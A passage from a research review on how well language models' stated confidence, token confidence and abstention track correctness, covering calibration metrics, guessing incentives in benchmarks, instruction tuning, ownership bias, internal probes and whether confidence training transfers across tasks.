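Kumaran's abstention experiment suggests that the two measures may track different things. Four models answered without reasoning first, and their ratings of their own answers were better at predicting whether they would later abstain than whether the answers were correct. The median difference in AUC was 0.13 for ratings on a worded scale, compared with 0.02 for token confidence, which predicted abstention and correctness about equally well. Token confidence also predicted correctness better than the ratings did, with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65.

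This difference can arise even if ratings are just imprecise estimates of correctness. For example, if a model abstains whenever its rating falls below 60%, the rating predicts abstention perfectly, however poorly it predicts whether the answer is right. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that token confidence could account for. What remained still predicted abstention (median AUC 0.64) but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49). The ratings therefore seem to partly reflect the model's readiness to stand by an answer, which has little to do with whether the answer is right. This inference assumes that token confidence captures nearly all the evidence about correctness that the ratings contain.

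Kumaran found further support in the internal activity of Gemma 4. A simple classifier was applied to this activity just after the model answered, before it was offered the chance to abstain. The classifier predicted whether the model would abstain with an AUC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUC of only 0.66. Changing the activity in a direction linked to stated confidence, but not to token confidence, also changed how often the model abstained.

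Similar prompts may explain part of the result. The rating and the choice both came from prompts that showed the model its previous answer, whereas token confidence came from its original response. Kumaran reworded the abstention prompt and got similar results, but the new version still showed the answer.

Four reasoning models showed the same pattern for stated confidence, with a positive difference in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. But token confidence no longer predicted correctness clearly better than stated confidence, which did better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes one, so the probability of the final token reveals little about how uncertain the model was earlier.

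Token confidence shows how strongly the preceding text favours a particular answer, and it is a fair guide to the evidence when answers are short and involve no reasoning. Stated confidence also seems to reflect how readily the model commits to an answer. Agreement between repeated answers shows how stable they are, and abstention depends on caution as well as confidence. The claim in *GIScholarBench* is about assertive behaviour, so stated confidence may be more relevant to that claim than token confidence, even where stated confidence is a worse guide to correctness.

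### Why accuracy affects ECE

Expected calibration error (ECE) is hard to compare across models because it depends on their accuracy as well as their confidence. If two models state the same high confidence for every answer, the more accurate one usually has the lower ECE.

The lower ECE is real, and the more accurate model's figures mislead its users less. But it doesn't show that the model is any better at judging its own answers, or that it is less inclined to be confident. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, therefore propose accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE), which compares two models in three ways:

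- only on questions that both models got right or both got wrong
- on all questions, after giving the more accurate model's wrong answers more weight until its accuracy matches the other's
- on a common set of candidate answers that both models rate

The invented example below uses the second method to lower the accuracy of models A and C to that of model B.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Confidence in every answer | ECE | ECE at 60% accuracy |
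|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| B | 60% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.30 |

Yang and colleagues compared small models with large ones, and reasoning modes with standard ones. In many cases, the adjustment changed which model had the better ECE or Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and outcome). Depending on the adjustment method and the measure of confidence, the original leader lost its lead in 0% to 53% of the comparisons by size and in up to 65% of those by reasoning mode. For ECE, it kept its lead under all three methods in only 28% of 120 cases.

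The adjustment can overcorrect. Model C is perfectly calibrated, but after the adjustment it looks worse than model B, which is overconfident by 20 points. Reweighting raises the share of errors without letting the model lower its confidence in response, so it penalises justified confidence. Comparing only the questions with matching outcomes can cause the same problem, because it also selects answers according to whether they were right. If the ranking reverses under these two methods, accuracy contributed to the original ranking, but the new ranking is not necessarily fairer.

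### Matching the difficulty of the questions

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring difficulty without using the model's own results, as LifeEval does with life tables. The comparison still depends on how they match the questions.

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven open models on the same multiple-choice questions in English and in translations into 16 African languages. The AUC of token confidence was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where the models were about half as accurate and ECE was 0.19 higher. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched, the difference in AUC almost disappeared. ECE was then 0.09 lower in the African languages, because the models had answered many of those English questions confidently but wrongly.

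Grimbly then compared questions of equal difficulty, judged by how often other models got the English version wrong. Between 54% and 91% of the original difference in AUC remained, depending on how Grimbly measured and weighted difficulty. Even at equal English difficulty, the models were less accurate in the African languages, so the remaining difference could come from weaker self-assessment or from questions that were harder to understand. Grimbly recommends reporting both the original and adjusted differences, and naming the questions and difficulty score used to calculate the adjusted one.

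The choice of measure also affected the gap between the languages, which was larger for stated confidence than for token confidence. In English, the two measures had about the same ECE, but in the African languages, ECE was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token confidence.

### A test that could decide the question

To find out whether overconfidence is one trait, researchers need to vary the task and the measure of confidence separately. Psychologists have used this design, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix, since 1959. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) adapts it to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as reasoning. Using the same confidence scale on every task could similarly make overconfidence look more consistent across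 tasks than it is.

The test would give the same tasks to at least 30 models from many developers. These could be the three tasks in *GIScholarBench* and a set of factual questions that range from very easy to very hard. Either all the models should have web search or none should.

Researchers would measure confidence in at least two ways on every task. After each answer, they could use a separate prompt to ask the model for the probability that the answer is right. They could also let the model keep or withdraw the answer, with one point for a right answer, a loss of k points for a wrong one, and zero for withdrawing. Keeping the answer gains points on average if its probability of being right is above k / (1 + k), which is 50% for a penalty of one point, 80% for four and 90% for nine. A model that keeps its answer at a penalty of four but withdraws it at nine is acting as if its confidence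 were between 80% and 90%, which researchers can compare with its accuracy. For open models, they could also measure token confidence on the short answers.

For a list, the model would give a probability for each entry. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) does something similar for long answers by asking for separate claims, each with its own confidence. For a citation list, the model would estimate the probability that each paper cites the seed paper or is cited by it. For research directions, it would estimate the probability that a later paper pursues each one. The model would also give the coverage estimate described earlier. As a second measure of confidence in coverage, it could then accept or refuse a bet that its list covers at least half the topics.

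Models should be allowed to decline a question, but they should still give their best guess and a confidence figure. If researchers dropped the declined questions, cautious models would be tested on easier questions than other models. Researchers should also record why a model declined. In *ConfidenceBench*, refusals were most common when models were asked to recall a specific word from a well-known text, and most of those refusals were about copyright rather than uncertainty.

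Difficulty scores should come from the errors of models that are not being tested. The researchers should run each task several times and reword the confidence questions between runs. The repeated runs would show how reliable each score is, which limits how strongly the scores can correlate.

### What the correlations would show

Researchers would calculate each model's signed overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) for every combination of task and measure, then correlate the results across models. They would need to hold accuracy constant, for example by comparing each model's confidence with that of other models of similar accuracy. Otherwise, two measures on the same task will seem to agree because the same accuracy is subtracted from both. If the two confidence measures and accuracy are all uncorrelated and have equal variance across models, the two overconfidence scores will still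 have a correlation of 0.5.

The next table shows invented correlations for three possible results, with accuracy held constant.

| Comparison | One trait | Separate failures | Artefact of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, different measures | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Different tasks, same measure | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Different tasks, different measures | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last row is the most important. If models that state too much confidence on titles also keep too many doubtful references, neither a shared task nor a shared confidence scale can explain the similarity, so the similarity is good evidence of a trait. If the measures agree within each task but models rank differently from task to task, the failures are separate. If the rankings agree across tasks only when the measure is the same, they reflect how models use that measure. Real results would probably fall between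 these patterns, and the size of the correlations in the last row would show how strong the trait is.

Researchers should calculate these correlations separately for each pair of tasks, because combining tasks of different difficulty can also produce false agreement. Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between stated confidence and a signal from the models' internal activity. After they adjusted both measures to match accuracy in each combination of model and task, the overall correlation rose to 0.83. The increase mostly reflected differences in difficulty, since both measures were now high on easy tasks and low on hard ones.

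### Reporting results by task and with their sign

A single score such as expected calibration error (ECE) can hide errors that need opposite corrections. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and word recall, but slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain day. Lowering its confidence on everything would improve its calibration on the puzzles but worsen it on the unanswerable questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so it would need higher confidence throughout.

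For each task, researchers should report accuracy, average confidence and the signed difference between them, with a margin of error. They should also report AUC, because ECE can be low even when confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted their measures to match accuracy, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement between repeated answers (0.04 compared with 0.07), because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy. But agreement was about twice as good at separating questions by how likely the model was to be right.

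A high ECE may also be easy to correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reduced the ECE of stated confidence from between 0.16 and 0.27 to at most 0.032 by matching each worded rating to how often answers with that rating were correct on separate questions. The ratings were informative, but the percentages originally assigned to them were wrong.

Reports should also include the full prompts, the rule for grading answers, and the number of replies that were refusals or had no readable confidence figure. Kim and Kang found that a stricter grading rule changed the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence by 0.18 when they measured token confidence after a bare question, but by less than 0.01 when they measured it after the original prompt.

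## Causes that could act on every task

A correlation between tasks would show that some models are generally more overconfident than others, but it wouldn't explain why. Reading 3 requires a common cause, and researchers have studied three candidates: tests that reward guessing, a bias towards answers presented as the model's own, and an internal signal that controls how much confidence a model expresses.

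### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess because developers train and select them with tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Answering therefore has a higher expected score than declining, even when the model has only a 1% chance of being right.

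A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. With a 70% chance it loses 0.2 points, so it should decline.

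Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users' requests, and a reply of "I don't know" may get a lower grade than a helpful one with factual errors.

Scoring by accuracy can favour the model that guesses more. In a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on 20.8%. o4-mini had the higher accuracy even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

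A single instruction to guess when unsure made GPT-5-mini almost stop declining to answer. Its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had given without the instruction, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have answered incorrectly.

The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce errors in four other models. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published scores.

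| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

The scoring in a prompt doesn't explain all the guessing, however. In another test, the prompt said that declining would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer, so a model should have answered only when it was more than 75% likely to be right. All four models would have scored higher by declining every question, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right and that they were overconfident even when the scoring discouraged guessing.

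Models may have learned to guess in training, as the incentive argument implies, but the study didn't compare models trained under different scoring rules, so it didn't test this. The claim that benchmarks cause the guessing depends on how developers use benchmark scores to choose between models. The incentive doesn't make guessing inevitable, since Gemini 4 Argon almost never guesses wrongly on AA-Omniscience.

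### Guessing by a calibrated model

The incentive argument explains overconfident behaviour better than it explains miscalibration. Under ordinary grading, a perfectly calibrated model should still give an answer to which it assigns a 1% chance of being right, and could report that 1% if asked. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a model has zero calibration error if it gets every answer wrong but states 0% confidence each time.

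The same distinction applies to errors from pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, it might give all 365 dates equal probability. Those probabilities are well calibrated, but any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of them wrong.

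This result doesn't explain invented references well. A published paper's title usually appears in many places, such as its author's web page and other papers' reference lists, so the result gives no reason to expect many errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may store titles less reliably than a database does. False birthdays and false references could therefore have different origins, even if the same incentive leads models to state both without hedging.

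### Citation lists and research ideas

The incentive argument applies directly to the first task in *GIScholarBench*, where a false title and an admission of failure both score zero. For a citation list, it depends on how the grader scores the list:

- If the score is the number of correct references, adding a doubtful one can only help.
- If the score is the share of references that are correct, adding one helps only when it is more likely to be right than the average entry.
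- If one false reference makes the whole list wrong, a short list is safer. Twenty references that each have an independent 90% chance of being right have only a 12% chance of all being right, while three have a 73% chance.

The preprint suggests the last rule as a simple way to extend its theory to long answers, though it says counting the errors would be more natural. Outside benchmarks, people rarely check a list for missing references, so a model loses little by omitting a doubtful one. It is under pressure to guess mainly when asked for a fixed number of references.

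The argument is even weaker for research ideas. Graders can't mark most ideas as simply wrong, and they rarely check which directions are missing, so right-or-wrong grading doesn't reward a model for narrowing its list of ideas or leaving out a caveat.

Preferences for a confident style could extend the incentive to these tasks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Developers use such ratings to train reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during later training and can inherit the raters' preference. The paper adds that language-model graders make the problem worse. WildBench's grading instructions give both false statements and missing key information as examples of flaws in a reply that scores 5 or 6 out of 10, so a grader following them might treat an invented reference as no worse than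 an omission. This could encourage assertive replies in all three scholarly tasks, but neither paper tested it on citation lists or research ideas.

### Instruction tuning

Developers use instruction tuning to turn a pretrained base model into an assistant that follows requests. Tuned models are usually less well calibrated than base models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested whether this is due to the tuning itself or to the chat format, in which a template marks which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the assistant.

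The researchers gave six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They compared each base model with its tuned version, with and without the chat template. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of token confidence.

| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
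| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, tuning accounted for more than four fifths of the increase in expected calibration error (ECE), and the template accounted for the rest. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points.

These ECE values cover the model's confidence in all four options, including those it didn't choose. If the four probabilities add up to 100%, they average 25%, and 25% of the options are correct, so signed overconfidence is always zero. The increase in ECE therefore means that tuning made the probabilities too extreme, usually too high for the favoured option and too low for the others.

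The researchers then asked the models directly how confident they were in each option, using a percentage, a worded scale, or the probability of the word "true". The tuned models with the template had a higher ECE than the base models in all 18 combinations of model and method. Adding the template to a tuned model had a less consistent effect, lowering ECE in 6 of the 18.

Instruction tuning is a plausible common cause because nearly all chatbots go through it. But it combines several kinds of training, and this study didn't test which of them causes the overconfidence. It cites earlier work that found reward models tend to give higher scores to highly confident replies, whether or not they are correct. If so, tuning may pass raters' preference for confidence on to the model.

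### Answers presented as the model's own

The same study tested whether models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. The researchers put an answer in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. On MMLU, they did this for each of the four options. They repeated the test on school mathematics (GSM8K), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and MMLU questions without answer options. They also ran it on one commercial model, GPT-5.2.

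The table shows how many percentage points more confident the models were, on average, when the answer appeared as their own.

| Questions | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Worded scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| School mathematics | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Common misconceptions | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, no options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 only | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

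The largest of these differences was "up to 26%", according to the paper's summary. This is good evidence for a common cause of inflated confidence, because the answer stayed the same and only its apparent source changed. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect, making the models more confident in the user's answers.

The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer itself. On the multiple-choice questions, however, they also inserted into the model's message options it might never have chosen, and its confidence in some wrong options rose from near zero to as much as 60%.

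One remedy for overconfidence is to put the model's answer in a user message before asking how confident it is. This requires no further training, and on the multiple-choice questions it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method. Some improvement was likely there because three of the four options are wrong, so almost any prompt that lowers confidence overall will reduce ECE. But ECE also fell by 0.06 to 0.18 on the MMLU questions without options.

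The remedy leaves some overconfidence, since confidence in the four options still added up to well over 100%, and it would worsen the calibration of models that are already underconfident. It also changes only the confidence figure, so a false answer would sound as assertive as before. A user could apply the remedy to every entry in a citation list, but the study covers only questions with definite answers. The study also hasn't shown that this bias explains why models oversell their own research.

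### Debates that both sides expect to win

A debate can reveal overconfidence without an answer key, because only one side can win. If both sides are well calibrated, their stated chances of winning should average 50%. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models held 60 debates on six policy motions. Each model gave three speeches per debate and privately stated its chance of winning after each speech.

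The models put their chance of winning at 73% on average after the first speech, which they wrote before seeing any opposing argument, and at 83% after the last. In 62% of the debates, both sides gave estimates of 75% or more. College debaters in an earlier study gave an average of 65%, but their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves, so that differences in ability couldn't justify high confidence. When the prompt said only that the opponent was equally capable, average confidence rose from 64% to 75% during the debate. When the prompt said that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence started at 50% but still rose to 57%.

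In the debates between copies without stated odds, average opening confidence ranged from 43% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 77% for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so not every model began overconfident. Models that were more confident in these debates also tended to be more confident when debating other models, with a correlation of 0.67 calculated from the published averages. This suggests that each model has a stable confidence level, but both tests used the same task and scale.

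The results fit the idea that models are biased towards their own answers, since every model judged a debate in which it had written half the speeches. But Prasad and Nguyen didn't ask models to judge the same speeches as outside observers, so the high confidence could have another cause. The rise in confidence may also be partly due to the latest opposing speech being hidden at each rating, which meant a model had seen one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's.

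### Internal signals that carry over

Each layer of a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called its activity. Researchers look for a pattern of changes to these numbers, called a direction, that corresponds to confidence. One method is to subtract the average activity on low-confidence answers from the average on high-confidence ones. Kumaran used the 100 most confident and 100 least confident answers. Researchers can then add the direction to the model's activity, which is called steering, to see whether its behaviour changes.

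Directions that control stated confidence seem to work across several kinds of questions. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) derived a direction from competition mathematics problems and used it to steer three small models on other datasets. Stated confidence consistently shifted as intended on every dataset. Directions taken from base models also worked on the tuned versions, which suggests that tuning leaves at least part of the underlying signal intact.

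*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model stores a confidence signal before it states its rating. Steering this signal raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at two control positions in the text had no effect. These experiments, together with the shared components that Zhao and colleagues found, support a common mechanism for expressing confidence, at least when a model answers questions.

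### Signals of correctness that don't

Signals that predict whether an answer is correct carry over less well between tasks. Researchers detect them with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task don't carry over to others. It also describes earlier work in which probes worked on similar datasets but failed when the type of reasoning changed.

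*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports a similar decline. The best probes for Llama scored 0.46 to 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, on short-answer datasets close to the training data. Most probes largely failed on datasets further from it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activity for right and wrong answers became harder to separate as the new task became less like the training task. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports that more complex probes don't reliably solve the problem. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with references, probes often failed to transfer even between different parts of the same reference.

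A probe trained on one task can fail on another even when the model has a signal common to both. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements, including empirical, logical and ethical ones, and on forms of lying. Probes trained on one kind often did poorly on another, but a probe trained on all of them together did well. The models therefore had a general signal of truth alongside more specific ones.

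A probe trained on one task can miss the general signal because a specific one is stronger there. Suppose a model's activity has only three numbers. The first is a general signal of correctness, the second works only on task 1, and the third only on task 2. A probe trained on task 1 might learn the direction (1, 3, 0), and one trained on task 2 the direction (1, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is

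(1 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 0 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.1

so neither probe will work well on the other task. But the direction (1, 0, 0) carries some information about both. In the study, a related measure of similarity between probes predicted how well they transferred almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). The specific directions were also more effective for steering than the general ones.

Steering experiments mostly concern how much confidence a model expresses, while probe studies concern whether its answers are right. Models may therefore have a fairly general mechanism for expressing confidence but rely on different information in each task to judge correctness. This would help explain why confidence levels often seem more stable across tasks than overconfidence does. The explanation is tentative because the studies used different models and methods, and none tested whether one signal works for both factual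 questions and research directions.

Different ways of expressing uncertainty may also depend on different internal changes. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to state its confidence after answering. This reduced its expected calibration error from 0.38 to 0.05 but left its internal activity largely unchanged, apparently because the training sharpened a signal the model already had. Training a model to flag uncertain steps while reasoning changed the later layers much more.

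### Why a common cause can leave models ranked differently

In the earlier example of three models that always stated 90% confidence, a common cause left the models ranked differently on each task. More generally, suppose a model's overconfidence on a task has two parts:

overconfidence = b × c + u

Here c is the strength of the common cause in that model, b is how strongly the task responds to it, and u covers everything specific to that model and task. If b is 1 for both tasks, and the specific parts are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between tasks across models is

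r = s꜀² / (s꜀² + sᵤ²)

where s꜀ and sᵤ are the standard deviations of c and u.

If the common cause adds 20 points to every model's overconfidence, and the task-specific parts average zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, average overconfidence is 20 points on both tasks. But the correlation between the tasks is zero, because the common cause affects every model equally. If its effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation is 0.2, and at 10 points it is 0.5.

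Benchmarks that reward guessing could raise overconfident behaviour on every task, as readings 1 and 3 require. Most developers report results on many of the same benchmarks, so this incentive may affect their models about equally. If so, it would do little to produce the stable ranking in reading 2.

The same cause can also affect tasks differently. The incentive to guess is strong for titles (a large b) and weak for research ideas (a small b). A model that already gives nearly all its answers close to 100% confidence also has little room to become more confident.

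The size of ownership bias varies with both the model and the question set. When models stated percentages, Qwen3 30B was 35 points more confident in its "own" answers on MMLU but less than 1 point more confident on school mathematics. Llama 3.1 70B was 1.5 points more confident on MMLU and 17 points more confident on school mathematics. Calculated from the published results for the six open models, the correlation between the size of the bias on MMLU and on school mathematics is −0.69 for stated percentages, −0.03 for the probability of "true", and 0.19 for the worded scale.

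Average confidence fell on both MMLU and the mathematics questions when answers were presented as the user's, but the models with the largest bias on MMLU weren't consistently those with the largest bias in mathematics. A developer could therefore find a remedy that helps on both but be unable to tell from MMLU alone which models need it most for mathematics. However, six models are too few for reliable correlations, and the size of this bias isn't the same as total overconfidence.

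## Whether training on one task reduces overconfidence on another

Researchers have tested reading 4, that a correction learned on one task works on others, by training models to state their confidence more accurately. Most of these experiments find some improvement on questions unlike those in the training data. But on tasks where a model is very overconfident, lowering its confidence on every question is enough to improve calibration. The evidence would be stronger if the model also got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and if its calibration didn't get worse on easy questions.

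In an early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. This ability partly carried over to new tasks, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

### Building the training targets

Steyvers and colleagues used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the output they wanted. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on college-level multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and trivia (TriviaQA). Each example paired a question with an answer and a confidence figure, which they produced in four steps:

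1. Ask the model the question ten times.
2. Take its most frequent answer. The share of the ten replies that give this answer is the consistency score, s.
3. Among all questions in the dataset with the same score, find the share whose most frequent answer was right. Call this a(s).
4. Add a small random number ε between −0.05 and 0.05, so that the model doesn't just learn a few fixed values.

The target confidence is therefore

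ĉ = a(s) + ε

Suppose the model gives the same answer eight times out of ten, but only 35% of such answers in the dataset are right. The target is then about 0.35, not 0.8.

When the researchers left out the third step and used s as the target, GPT-4.1-mini discriminated about as well, but its expected calibration error (ECE) on new mathematics problems was 0.37 instead of 0.04. The step also ties the correction to a particular dataset. GPT-4.1-mini's consistency scores had an ECE of 0.27 on the full set of mathematics problems and 0.08 on the trivia, so a correction that suited the mathematics would be too strong for the trivia.

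### New questions and new subjects

The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's ECE before training and after training on each dataset separately. No test question appeared in the training data.

| Test questions | Before training | Trained on MMLU-Pro | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| TriviaQA | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

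Training on any one dataset reduced the error on all three, but this is weaker support for reading 4 than it appears because the test sets were unusually hard. The researchers had removed many of the questions on which the model gave the same answer all ten times, which tend to be the easy ones. GPT-4.1-mini was right on only 21% of the GSM8K test problems, whereas its most frequent answer was right on 46% of the full set. Its average confidence before training must have been about 96%, which is 75 points too high for the test problems but would have been only about 50 points too high for the full set. Almost any training that lowers confidence will reduce ECE on questions this hard.

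Training can also reduce ECE while making a model worse at the task. After GPT-4.1-mini was trained on trivia, its ECE on mathematics fell by half, but its accuracy there fell from 21% to 6%.

Discrimination is better evidence of transfer because a uniform drop in confidence doesn't affect it. Training on mathematics raised the AUC on MMLU-Pro from 0.52 to 0.62, and training on trivia raised the AUC on mathematics from 0.53 to 0.63. The model therefore learned something more general than a lower level of confidence, although training on mathematics lowered the AUC on trivia from 0.75 to 0.71.

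Steyvers and colleagues then trained both models on all three datasets together and tested them on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench). The table shows ECE.

| New subject | GPT-4.1-mini before | GPT-4.1-mini after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

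Calibration improved in medicine and law but got worse on misconception questions for both models. Before training, both answered about 80% of the misconception questions correctly and were already fairly well calibrated, so they had little overconfidence to correct. Training on much harder questions probably made them underconfident. Although GPT-4.1-mini's calibration got worse on the misconception questions, its AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.73, meaning it got better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

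### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

The same study also tested transfer to a new kind of judgement. Besides rating their confidence in a single answer, the models had to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. A model could do this by rating both questions and picking the one with the higher rating, so better ratings should lead to better choices.

Neither kind of training improved performance on the other task. After GPT-4.1-mini had learned to rate its answers, it was no better in the three new subjects at picking the question it went on to answer correctly, and its choices agreed slightly less often with its consistency scores. Training on pairs improved its choices but left the ECE of its ratings unchanged and their AUC 0.02 lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned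 two separate routines instead of two ways of expressing one sense of uncertainty.

The unchanged ECE is unsurprising because the pairs contained no confidence figures. The lack of improvement in AUC is stronger evidence against a common signal, though a failure to transfer doesn't rule one out.

Training on both judgements together mostly worked better than training on one. Compared with training on ratings alone, it lowered GPT-4.1-mini's ECE from 0.20 to 0.15 in law, from 0.18 to 0.15 in medicine, and from 0.18 to 0.13 on misconceptions, though the last was still above the 0.10 measured before any training. The model's choices between questions also improved. Llama's ratings improved too, but its choices were worse than after training on pairs alone, with the AUC against consistency scores falling from 0.69 to 0.66. Some of the benefit may come from having more training examples, since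 each kind of judgement had its own set.

If training doesn't transfer reliably between rating an answer and comparing two questions, developers can't assume that it will transfer between the scholarly tasks in *GIScholarBench*. Those tasks, recalling a title and judging how much of a field a list of ideas covers, are less alike.

### Two families of tasks

*Confidence is Not Universal*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that whether confidence training transfers depends on the type of task. In reasoning tasks, a model has to work out the answer, while in retrieval and copying tasks, it has to find the answer in some material and reproduce it. Confidence training carried over within each of these two families. But training on retrieval and copying didn't help with reasoning, and training across the families worsened both calibration and accuracy. The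 abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on school mathematics, using the share of ten attempts that were right as the target confidence. For one of them, Llama 3.2 3B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.21 to 0.06 on new problems of the same kind. It also fell on other reasoning tasks, from 0.47 to 0.18 on competition mathematics and from 0.23 to 0.06 on science questions.

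Only part of the reduction in ECE came from lower confidence. On competition mathematics, Llama's accuracy also rose from 41% to 57%. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell from about 89% to 74%, so better answers account for about half of the reduction. The training rewarded only the confidence figure, yet the model began to write longer solutions and to check its work when its confidence was low. It checked its work in 20% of its replies to school mathematics problems, up from under 1.5%.

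The harm between families is the most direct challenge to the idea of a single confidence scale. A correction that has no effect on a new task may just be too weak. If it makes calibration worse, the lesson from one task seems to be wrong for the other. One way to picture this is to split the chance of a right answer into two parts:

P(right answer) = P(right passage) × P(right reasoning, given the right passage)

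Suppose a model has a 70% chance of finding the relevant clause in a contract, and a 90% chance of interpreting it correctly if it does. Its confidence in its answer should be 63%. A model trained only on copying could learn to estimate its chance of finding the right text but ignore its chance of misinterpreting it. On a mathematics problem that states all the necessary facts, the chance of finding them is close to 100%, so this model would be overconfident whenever the reasoning was difficult.

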